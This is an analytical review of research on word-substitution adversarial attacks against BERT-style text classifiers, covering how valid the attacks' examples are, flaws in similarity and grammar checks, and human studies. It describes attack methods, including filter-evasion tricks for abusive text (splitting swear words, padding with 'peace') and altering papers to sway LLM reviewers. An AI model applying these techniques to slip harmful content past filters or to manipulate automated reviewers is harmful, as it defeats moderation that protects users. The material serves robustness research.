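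Morris and colleagues used TextFooler and TFAdjusted to attack all 9,595 short film reviews in their training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 successful examples, and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each batch to a separate copy of the training data and trained BERT on each copy from five random starting points. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test reviews, and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. They found no significant change in robustness from either batch when they attacked the retrained models on 1,000 test reviews.

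Robustness varied considerably from one starting point to the next. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance. But the experiment by Morris and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of quality, because one batch was nine times the size of the other.

Yoo and Qi (2021), from the same group as Morris and colleagues, got a better result in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. They generated new examples before each of three rounds of training, so that every batch targeted the current model. The number of examples equalled about a fifth of the training set, and the constraints were strict. Training against an attack cut that attack's success rate by up to 70%. It also made the models harder to fool with a second attack that drew its replacement words from a different source. The null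 result of 2020 probably reflects the use of one fixed batch of examples, and it does not show that adversarial training fails on text.

### Valid texts that the strict thresholds discard

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. But if the strict constraints also reject many texts that do preserve both, BERT may look robust merely because the attack had few substitutions left to try.

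One of the ten printed examples suggests that this happens. TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction moved from negative with 99.1% confidence to positive with 86.6%. The new phrase is a little odd, but few readers would think the reviewer had changed their mind. TFAdjusted found no successful attack on that review.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, measured how many replacements a word-similarity threshold of 0.9 allows. The 65,713 words in the counter-fitted embedding have an average of 0.72 neighbours each at that threshold, or 2.63 if words with no neighbours are excluded. These averages imply that only about 27% of the words, counting rare and common ones equally, have any permitted replacement. The other checks then rule out some of those replacements.

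With so few options, clever search hardly helps. Berger and colleagues attacked BERT on short film reviews under Yoo and colleagues' constraints, which include TFAdjusted's word threshold but not its sentence check or grammar checker. Choosing positions and replacements at random, with repeated tries, succeeded on 17.3% of the reviews. A TextFooler-style search succeeded on 17.0%, and the best search on 22.0%. Berger and colleagues call the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. They also read the result as a sign that the models are "very brittle", since swapping in one of only two or three near-identical words was often enough to change the label. That reading is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low success rate shows robustness.

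Such losses are likely because Morris and colleagues set the thresholds where the average rating reached "agree". Many individual swaps below a threshold may still be good, but the attack can't use them. In the notes to their published code, they state that the 0.98 threshold preserved meaning "without being overly restrictive". But their surveys measured the quality of the texts that passed each threshold and did not count the acceptable texts it rejected.

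Raising the word-similarity threshold also discards true synonyms first and leaves an attack that mostly changes word endings. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates true synonyms from other kinds of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.433 against other forms of the same word, such as "films" for "film". The second score is below chance because different forms of a word tend to be closer together in the embedding than synonyms are.

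LanguageTool misses most of the wrong verb endings it was meant to catch. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per text. Chiang and Lee also examined TFAdjusted's output and found that its substitutions were often ungrammatical changes of verb form, despite the official error rate of zero.

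The strict success rate can therefore be too low, because it leaves out reviews that a good synonym would have flipped, or too high, because it includes some that only a grammatical mistake flipped. Under the standard that Morris and colleagues set, an ungrammatical text should not count as a success. Under a looser standard that requires only that the correct label stay the same, most of these texts are still valid, since a wrong verb ending seldom turns a good review into a bad one. The rate is then mainly too low, and TFAdjusted's 10.6% on short film reviews is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often a valid change of wording could make BERT misclassify a review.

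TextAttack's documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* advises researchers to derive their thresholds from human evaluation. This is better than copying a number from an earlier paper, but if judges rate only the texts that pass, their ratings will nearly always favour a stricter cut-off. To learn how many acceptable texts a threshold excludes, researchers would have to show judges a sample of the rejected texts as well.

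## Synonym attacks whose replacement words are not synonyms

The 2020 reevaluation attributed TextFooler's bad examples to loose thresholds. But a threshold can only filter the replacement words an attack proposes, and two later studies found that most of those words were poor substitutes for the originals. In 2021 Hauser and colleagues asked people whether single swaps preserved meaning, and in 2022 Chiang and Lee looked the swaps up in WordNet.

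### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against two BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts for each. One classifier sorted short Yelp reviews into positive and negative. The other sorted articles from the AG News dataset into world, sports, business and science.

They then took 100 swaps from each attack and showed crowdworkers only the old word and the new one. For another 100 swaps per attack, workers saw the two words in an 11-word stretch of the text, with the change highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each pair shown alone, and five rated each pair shown in context.

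In a first trial, many workers agreed that "good" could replace "bad" without changing the meaning. Hauser and colleagues therefore added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence and still mean different things. They also mixed in pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to screen out careless workers.

| Attack | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Acceptable in context |
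|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A swap counted as acceptable if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). No attack's average reached 4, the neutral point. BAE had the lowest ratings even though it requires the highest sentence similarity of the four attacks. PWWS's ratings fell the most when workers saw the context, which suggests that its WordNet synonyms often matched a different sense of the word.

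Many of the replacement words were also rare. The median word that TextFooler removed occurred 4,240 times in the Yelp training data, and the median word it inserted occurred 19 times. PWWS and BAE showed the same pattern, but BERT-Attack's replacements were nearly as common as the originals. Failing on rare words is a real weakness in a classifier, but a different one from failing on ordinary rewording.

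### From single swaps to whole examples

An altered text usually contains several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap in it is acceptable. This is stricter than requiring only that the text's correct label stay the same.

Let q be the share of swaps that people found acceptable, and p(i) the share of successful examples that contain exactly i swaps. Hauser and colleagues estimate:

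share of valid examples ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so about 24% of its one-swap examples should be valid, about 6% (0.24 × 0.24) of its two-swap examples, and about 1% of its three-swap examples. With ten swaps, the chance that an example is valid is below one in a million.

When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, it replaced an average of 16% of the words on Yelp and 24% on AG News, or roughly seven words per review and ten per article. Only 26% of the Yelp examples and 11% of the AG News examples differed from the original by one or two words, so most of the valid examples in the estimate must come from this minority.

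Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning. They put the share that did at around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

By this standard, TextFooler's valid success rate on AG News would be about 3.4% (4% of 85.0%), which is only a lower bound on BERT's true vulnerability.

### Are the swaps independent?

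Raising q to the power i treats the swaps as independent, each with the same chance of being acceptable. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, since each swap affects the ones that follow, but they expect the estimate to be too high, for two reasons.

They assume that people judge a text with several changes more harshly than they judge each change alone. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their other reason is that once a swap can flip the label, every attack except PWWS picks the candidate that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Final swaps should therefore be milder than average and earlier swaps worse, which makes it less likely that all the swaps in a long series are acceptable.

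But in a one-swap example, the only swap is also the final one, so it should be better than average. The same argument therefore implies that the estimate is too low for one-swap examples, which probably make up most of the valid ones.

The 6% estimate could also be too low because some words have good synonyms and others have none, so acceptable swaps may cluster in certain texts. If they clustered completely, 24% of two-swap examples would be valid. The estimate is also uncertain because of the sample size. With 24 acceptable swaps out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 16% to 32%, which puts the share of valid two-swap examples between 2% and 10%.

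The range of 96% to 99% is therefore more precise than the evidence allows. Still, most of these successes could be valid by Hauser and colleagues' standard only if the clustering were extreme.

### A defence that faced only half a test

Hauser and colleagues support their case with a two-step defence. The first step adds an altered copy of each training text, with the same label, to the training data. To make the copy, a program finds the words that most influence the model and replaces up to 40% of the text's words with neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding. It accepts any neighbour with a similarity above 0.5 and favours the more distant ones, because attacks do too.

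The second step takes place when the model classifies a text. The program makes eight copies of the text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each with neighbours, and adds up the model's scores for each label across the copies. It then chooses the label with the highest total.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary BERT | After retraining | After retraining and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
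| AG News, PWWS | 16.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 33.3% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

The starting rates for PWWS and BERT-Attack are lower than in the earlier table because Hauser and colleagues required each new word to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the old one, as TextFooler already did. This requirement alone cut PWWS's success rate on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4%. It also left BAE with so few successes that they did not test the defence against that attack.

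They reran the attacks on the retrained model, so the middle column of results shows how well it resisted new attacks. They tested the voting step without new attacks, by putting the examples that had fooled the retrained model through the vote and counting how many got their correct label back. A real attacker would query the whole system and keep changing the text until the vote came out wrong.

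Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they expect the whole system would still be difficult to attack because random replacements make it harder to tell which words matter. However, the rates below 5% show only that voting corrects the labels of examples designed for a different system, and small changes often undo such examples. Blanking out a random 5% of each text restored the correct label for about 60% of them.

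The success of retraining also does not show that the original examples were invalid, since training can correct genuine errors too. A model trained to keep its label when 40% of the words change might learn to ignore real changes in meaning, as the robust models described earlier did. Hauser and colleagues did not test for this side effect, though they call it debatable whether text altered this heavily is still a valid input.

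A simpler experiment is more informative about TextFooler's published success rates. The attack includes a sentence check that compares each new text only with the previous altered version. Removing this check raised the success rate on AG News by less than 4 points, to 88.8%, so the check had hardly been restricting the attack. Keeping the check at its usual threshold but comparing each text with the original reduced the success rate to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp.

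### Synonyms for the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee asked where the bad swaps come from, starting with PWWS. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them all. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for a course of action, and the synonyms for that sense are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS may therefore turn the review into "I highly urge it".

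Chiang and Lee examined the 26,600 words replaced in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News. They used software to guess the sense of each original word from its context, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym for that sense. It was a synonym for that sense in 20.2% of cases, a synonym only for some other sense in 75.4%, and another form of the same word in 3.8%. (An appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the first two groups in the same attack, with 6.7% in none of the three.) In one article about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood, the attack replaced "blood" with "lineage".

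These percentages depend on software choosing the right sense of each word. When it chooses wrongly, a good synonym can count as a bad one. A synonym for a closely related sense may also be harmless. Even so, the human ratings support the same conclusion, since the workers in the 2021 study accepted only 13% of PWWS's swaps in context.

### Candidate lists with almost no synonyms

The other attacks take their candidates from a word embedding or from BERT's predictions. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News articles and collected the top 30 candidates that each method offered for them. On average, the lists contained:

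| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even in the best source of replacement words, only about one candidate in 136 was a synonym for the right sense of the original word. For "Private" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", the embedding's candidates included "Camera", "Undercover" and "Soldier". BERT's candidates, generated with the word hidden, included "google" and "baltimore". TextFooler changed the headline to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

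When TextFooler attacked BERT, it replaced roughly 49,500 words, and only 0.8% of the replacements were synonyms for the right sense. The share was 0.7% in the embedding's candidate lists, so the attack's constraints and search barely raised it. The constraints should remove the worst candidates, but the share may have stayed low because the search picks the remaining candidates that most damage the prediction.

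A word outside WordNet's synonym lists can still be an acceptable replacement. Only about 9% of TextFooler's swaps used a synonym for any sense of the original word or another form of that word, but people in the 2021 study accepted 24%. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the large "everything else" group, so their count exaggerates how many swaps were unacceptable. It does show that these attacks rarely replace words with synonyms.

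### What the automatic checks miss

Similarity scores and grammar checkers are supposed to filter out bad replacement words. As the tests of TFAdjusted's constraints showed, word similarity separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but ranks different forms of the same word above true synonyms. Chiang and Lee also found that it scored only 0.627 at separating synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for the wrong sense, on the same scale, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

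This happens because such an embedding has a single vector for each word, whatever the context, so "urge" is exactly as close to "recommend" in a film review as in a travel warning. Word similarity was much better at detecting random words, scoring 0.900 for common words and 0.919 for rare ones. A similarity threshold can therefore remove antonyms and nonsense while leaving the wrong-sense replacements that make up most of PWWS's swaps.

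Sentence encoders take context into account, but on average they score texts with antonyms about as similar to the original as texts with synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that the scores for good and bad swaps overlapped so heavily that no cut-off could separate them. Comparing whole texts instead of the 15 words around each swap raised all the scores further.

Chiang and Lee tried a stronger encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, which was then the best model in a widely used library of sentence encoders, but judged it unable to filter out invalid swaps. Two smaller models trained to match human similarity ratings were better on average at distinguishing antonyms from synonyms, but at least one of them still could not reliably separate right word senses from wrong ones.

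Hauser and colleagues viewed both scores more favourably. In their data, people were much more likely to accept swaps with high word similarity or sentence similarity. However, they pooled swaps from all four attacks, and BERT-Attack and BAE contributed many unrelated words, which are the easiest to filter out. A score can do well on such a mixture and still fail to separate a good synonym from a plausible but wrong one. They also found acceptable swaps at low scores, so a strict cut-off discards some good examples.

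The grammar check also misses errors. In Chiang and Lee's test with wrong verb forms, LanguageTool flagged no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers" or "the computes giant plans to has". TFAdjusted, which relies on LanguageTool, changed "turmoil in world oil market" to "turmoil in world oil marketed", and this counted as a successful attack.

An attack tries candidates until one passes every check and fools the classifier. If a checker misses some kind of error, the attack is likely to produce sentences with that error, even if the checker performs well on ordinary text. Chiang and Lee therefore recommend testing the checkers on the kind of abnormal sentences that attacks produce.

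### Attacking the similarity checker

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) had already proposed such a test. A typical attack involves the classifier under attack and a similarity model that checks whether an altered text is close enough to the original. A text that preserves the original meaning but is misclassified is a first-order adversarial example. If the similarity model accepts a text whose meaning has changed, that text is a second-order example, regardless of the classifier's output.

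In one example from the paper, an entailment model correctly predicted that "Two men are sitting down" followed from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. Two word swaps turned "Two men are sitting down" into "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly changed its prediction to contradiction. The Universal Sentence Encoder still scored the two versions as similar, so an ordinary attack would have counted the new prediction as an error.

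To find such cases, Morris attacked the similarity model directly. The attack replaces words with their WordNet antonyms and succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity score stays above the threshold. To find first-order examples, a second attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, under the same similarity threshold. Both attacks use the language model GPT-2 to reject words that are too unlikely in their context.

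Morris ran both attacks at a series of thresholds, usually from 0.75 to 1. The constraint robustness curve plots the first-order success rate on the vertical axis against the second-order rate on the horizontal axis. Both rates tend to rise as the threshold falls. With a good similarity model, the curve climbs steeply at first, because lowering the threshold admits many synonym texts before many antonym texts.

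The Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic, or ACCS, reduces the curve to a single number:

ACCS = area under the curve ÷ (highest first-order rate × highest second-order rate)

The division is necessary because some attacks fail even with no similarity threshold, so neither rate necessarily reaches 100%. In Morris's worked example, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the area by the product of the rates, 0.21, gives an ACCS of 0.5. The ACCS would be 1 if every first-order success appeared before any second-order one, and 0 if the order were reversed. Because it covers the whole range of thresholds, it can be used to compare similarity models whose scores are on different scales.

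Morris compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which matches the individual words of two texts using vectors that depend on context. The test covered three classifiers on each of three datasets, with 100 texts per attack. The encoder had the higher ACCS in all nine cases, though by only 0.001 in one. Its scores ranged from 0.383 to 0.730, and BERTScore's ranged from 0.290 to 0.590. The result was unexpected because earlier research had found BERTScore better at recognising misleading paraphrases.

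At any threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. Morris takes this as a sign that most examples found by ordinary attacks may be genuine errors by the classifier. The experiment does not support that conclusion well. Every success of the synonym attack was counted as first-order, but the replacements come from WordNet, and most of PWWS's WordNet swaps used the wrong sense. Many of the supposed first-order examples may therefore be second-order ones. The antonym attack was also harder, since it had to change at least three words, while the synonym attack could succeed by changing one.

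Morris also cites the reevaluation of TextFooler and GeneticAttack as finding that people judged the meaning to be preserved around 65% of the time. That figure may come from TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 out of 5, which is 65.6% of the maximum rating, not the share of examples that kept their meaning. ACCS is more useful for choosing between two similarity models than for estimating how many of an attack's successes are valid.

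### Similarity scores in papers of 2025 and 2026

Several recent attack papers still rely on these scores as evidence that meaning survived. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure how well an altered text preserves the original meaning. Their attack can reward similarity during training, but the final version gives that reward no weight. They acknowledge setting no explicit grammar constraint.

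Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, use the same encoder to compare three attacks, whose average scores range from 0.83 to 0.93. In their examples, "powerful" is replaced with "short" in a description of a film, and "Wednesday" with "Thursday" as the day a law passed. They say that relying on embedding similarity alone may be a flaw, because names can have similar vectors without being interchangeable.

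Some papers have replaced the old encoder with newer ones, but the method is the same. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) measures meaning with all-mpnet-base-v2 and calls it "ideal for measuring semantic preservation", although Chiang and Lee had found that this encoder could not filter out bad swaps. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) compares vectors from T5, another language model, and sets a similarity threshold of 0.94. PWWS-style WordNet replacement also remains in use, for instance in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025).

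BERTScore has become common too. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) altered scientific papers to influence language models reviewing them. The texts that BERT-Attack altered had an average BERTScore of 0.983, and the paper describes changes of this kind as "subtle and semantically faithful". Its own example of a BERT-Attack change replaces "implicit relation discovery" with "explicit relation discovery".

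Some researchers have repeated the criticism in a weaker form. *YESciEval* (2025), a paper on language models that grade scientific answers, cites both the 2021 and 2022 studies but describes the low quality of synonym attacks as "conjectured". This overlooks the 800 swaps that Hauser and colleagues had people rate. The paper does conclude that anyone using such attacks would need human raters to check the quality of the text.

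Other papers add a second kind of check. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) scores meaning with BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, and adds some manual evaluation. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) combines BERTScore with ratings from GPT-4o and has three people check 300 pairs of texts. It reports that at least 92% of the rewrites stayed fluent and "topically faithful", but a text can stay on topic while reversing its claim. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) asks a language model whether two texts are equivalent and compares its answers with those of two people on 150 examples.

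## What human readers make of successful attacks

Hauser and colleagues concluded that almost none of TextFooler's examples preserved meaning, but they had people rate individual word substitutions rather than whole texts. A negative review can still be clearly negative after several bad substitutions. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people about complete texts in their 2023 study of validity and naturalness.

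### A survey of 378 readers

They ran nine word-replacement attacks from the TextAttack library against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The texts were IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews of at most 50 words. Four of the attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. A fifth, CLARE, takes its replacements from a language model that fills in missing words, as BERT-Attack and BAE do. FGA (a faster version of GeneticAttack), IGA and PSO each improve a population of altered texts. The ninth, by Kuleshov and colleagues, builds up its changes step by step, as TextFooler does.

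Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, mixed together and shown one at a time. They labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. Those who suspected a computer marked the words they thought it had changed. They then saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many. Finally, they compared these four texts with their originals.

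| Attack | Given the original label | Suspected of computer alteration | Changed words found when readers knew the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
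| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the untouched texts, so the attacks did not cause all of the mismatches. If people also misjudge 11% of the altered texts that kept their sentiment, the share that lost it can be roughly estimated. That share is about 22% if all of those texts now clearly express the opposite sentiment, and about 44% if they only became ambiguous and readers guessed.

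The same calculation gives 4% to 7% for TextFooler and 43% to 86% for BAE, from roughly 200 answers each. TextFooler's figure is close to the 8% of mismatches that Jin and colleagues found for film reviews. It is also compatible with the much lower estimate by Hauser and colleagues, who required every swap to preserve meaning. Survey participants compared altered texts with the originals and rated the preservation of meaning at 2.11 on average, on a scale where 2 meant "somehow" and 4 meant "yes".

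### How the survey differs from earlier studies

The survey contradicts earlier studies mainly on naturalness and on particular attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks. Three of them used no human judges, and only one reported more than 20. That paper had 297 judges but tested naturalness only at the level of single words. The papers mostly tested their own attacks, often without asking whether a text looked suspicious. The BAE paper, for instance, used three judges. The survey asked a much larger group the same questions about nine attacks, and it included original texts to show how often readers make mistakes or suspect tampering in unaltered text.

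The 60.3% suspicion rate is probably too high for the attacks' usual output, because the study used many heavily altered texts, which made people more suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately spread the texts over different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, and about 27% of the answers in the first part concerned texts with between 35% and 40% of their words changed. By comparison, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in short film reviews when Jin and colleagues attacked BERT. The amount of change had no detectable effect on whether readers gave the original label.

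Readers who knew the number of changed words found 52.4% of them. Random guessing would have found roughly a quarter, since on average about a quarter of the words in these texts had been changed. When readers did not know the number, they found 45.3% of the changed words in the texts they had called computer-altered.

Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they called "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they called "very clear", which is close to the rate for unaltered texts.

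Dyrmishi and colleagues report, surprisingly, that readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. The researchers may have swapped the two answers. Their questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "no" meant that the reader saw an error. If so, errors raised suspicion. A swap would also explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest errors when readers saw only the altered texts but the most added errors when they also saw the originals, while CLARE shows the reverse.

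### People as attackers

If most machine-made examples are poor, the attacks may be missing good word changes that a person might find, or there may be few good changes to find. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this with 43 crowdworkers.

After some practice, each worker altered four IMDB reviews to fool RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa had classified 93.8% of the test reviews correctly. Workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each round of changes, the screen showed the model's new prediction and its confidence, and highlighted the words that most influenced the model. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds per review.

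Crowdworkers fooled the model on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to follow strict rules on meaning and grammar. In a practice task without those rules, they had succeeded on 86%. Researchers with experience in language processing, who also had to follow the rules, succeeded less often than the crowdworkers.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews and asked other people to rate the sentiment of every text. The valid success rates in the table are calculated from the two columns before them. They are approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. Query counts cover only successful texts that kept their sentiment.

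| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid success rate | Average queries | Texts with more grammar errors than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 | 56.5% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 | 92.4% |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 | 37.1% |

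People did not produce more valid examples than the programs. The original sentiment survived in 90% of the reviews that people edited without fooling the model, but in only 58% of those that fooled it. This suggests that people often succeeded by changing the review's meaning, even though the rules forbade it.

Valid examples were nevertheless common if validity only requires readers to recognise the original sentiment. TextFooler's 92% is far above the 13.9% that TFAdjusted achieved against BERT on IMDB, where the attack also had to preserve meaning and grammar. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which fooled the model, but readers of the full review still gave it the most negative rating possible. In a long review, other sentences can make the verdict clear when one has lost its meaning. The short texts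 in the 2023 survey gave readers less context, which may be why BAE did much worse there.

Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, Mozes and colleagues also found no significant difference in naturalness between texts written by people and those generated by any of the automated attacks. The comparison included only about 48 human-written texts, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

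People's clearest advantage was that they needed fewer attempts, averaging 10.9 queries for a valid success against hundreds or thousands for the programs. That count leaves out the queries used to highlight influential words, and people were slow, taking an average of 111 minutes over the four reviews. Mozes and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing success rates may be misleading, because nobody can ask a person to try thousands of alterations.

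### How people chose their words

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, re-examined the texts that had kept their sentiment to see how people's changes differed from automated ones. People used more common replacements. On average, their replacements were a little under twice as rare as the original words in the model's training data, while TextFooler's were about 12 times as rare. Hauser and colleagues had linked TextFooler's success to rare words, but the human examples show that a classifier can also fail when the replacements are fairly ordinary.

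As measured by a counter-fitted embedding, people's replacements were closer in meaning to the original words than those of TextFooler, BAE or PSO, and about as close as GeneticAttack's. Sentiment words made up a slightly larger share of the words people replaced (22.9%) than of those TextFooler replaced (19.8%). People preferred to edit the beginning and end of a review, although changes there did not lower the model's confidence more than changes in the middle. The habit may therefore reflect where readers pay attention.

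Most of the change in the model's confidence came early, and edits after about the sixth round had much less effect. Mozes and colleagues suggest that attack designers could copy some of people's editing habits, but 170 altered reviews from one website are too few to show which habits made people efficient.

### Rewriting whole statements

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had people and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrite whole statements rather than replace one word at a time. They targeted a classifier that distinguishes true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. An attacker had up to ten attempts to get a story misclassified, and had to keep its meaning, grammar, natural style and approximate length.

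Readers cannot tell from the text whether a story is true, so Pfründer and colleagues tested validity by checking whether the content had survived. They showed 349 people a three-sentence summary of the original story and asked how realistically each version followed from it. The human rewrites were rated lower than the originals, so the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. They excluded none of Llama's rewrites for this reason. A short summary leaves out many details, so this check would miss a rewrite that changed one of those details.

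Among the remaining statements, Llama made 90.6% of the lies look true but only 4.2% of the truths look false. People had similar success with both, at 52.7% and 52.2%. They needed an average of 4.5 attempts to reach their largest effect, compared with 3.0 for Llama. If the 70 excluded rewrites counted as failed attacks, the overall human success rate would fall from about 52% to about 40%.

Many of Llama's successes did not require adversarial instructions. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it only to paraphrase the statements, without mentioning lies, a single attempt made the classifier accept 35.4% of the lies, compared with 53.8% for the first attempt with adversarial instructions. Ordinary paraphrasing can therefore change the classifier's answers even when nobody is attacking it, which makes it fragile.

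*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of classifier, reported similar results on validity. Given a summary, 244 readers rated how realistic the statements were. The original lies averaged 3.89, versions rewritten to fool people 3.83, and versions rewritten to fool a model 3.85. The differences were not statistically significant. Poor validity is therefore not inevitable in text attacks, and swapping words one by one may cause much of it.

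### When an unnatural text is still a threat

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reject the assumption that a text must look unaltered to be dangerous. Someone sending abuse wants it to get past the filter and be understood by the recipient, so the attack still works if the recipient notices odd spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore give priority to fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries, and treat small changes and good prose as secondary.

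They also define validity by the attacker's purpose. An altered abusive comment is valid if it remains abusive, and an altered spam message if it remains illegal or a waste of time, however the rest of the text changes. In one example, PWWS turned "toaster" into "wassailer" and replaced a swear word with "bally", which made the text much less offensive. A real-world attacker would instead put a space in the middle of the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end.

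Chen and colleagues built an attack called ROCKET that adds distracting words to a text, then misspells words or breaks them up until a filter's decision changes. They compared it with earlier attacks on BERT, giving every attack only the filter's decision, not its confidence. Three people rated how well samples of the altered texts preserved the harmful meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly).

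The strongest version of DeepWordBug had the highest success rate on a set of offensive tweets, 85.4%, against 72.4% for ROCKET and 56.8% for BERT-Attack. But across these tweets and another set of abusive posts, ROCKET scored 1.98 for validity, DeepWordBug 1.03 and BERT-Attack 0.35. ROCKET's text also looked the most obviously tampered with. An attacker who wants to keep the abuse intact would probably still choose ROCKET, despite its lower success rate.

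Attacks were less successful on spam, a standard example in arguments like this. None succeeded on more than 6.5% of the messages in either of two email collections. Chen and colleagues therefore do not show that crude alterations usually got spam past a BERT filter, though they are right that a spammer can do without elegant prose. ROCKET's method also leaves obvious traces. For abusive posts, it added 180 copies of "peace", which a simple rule could detect or remove.

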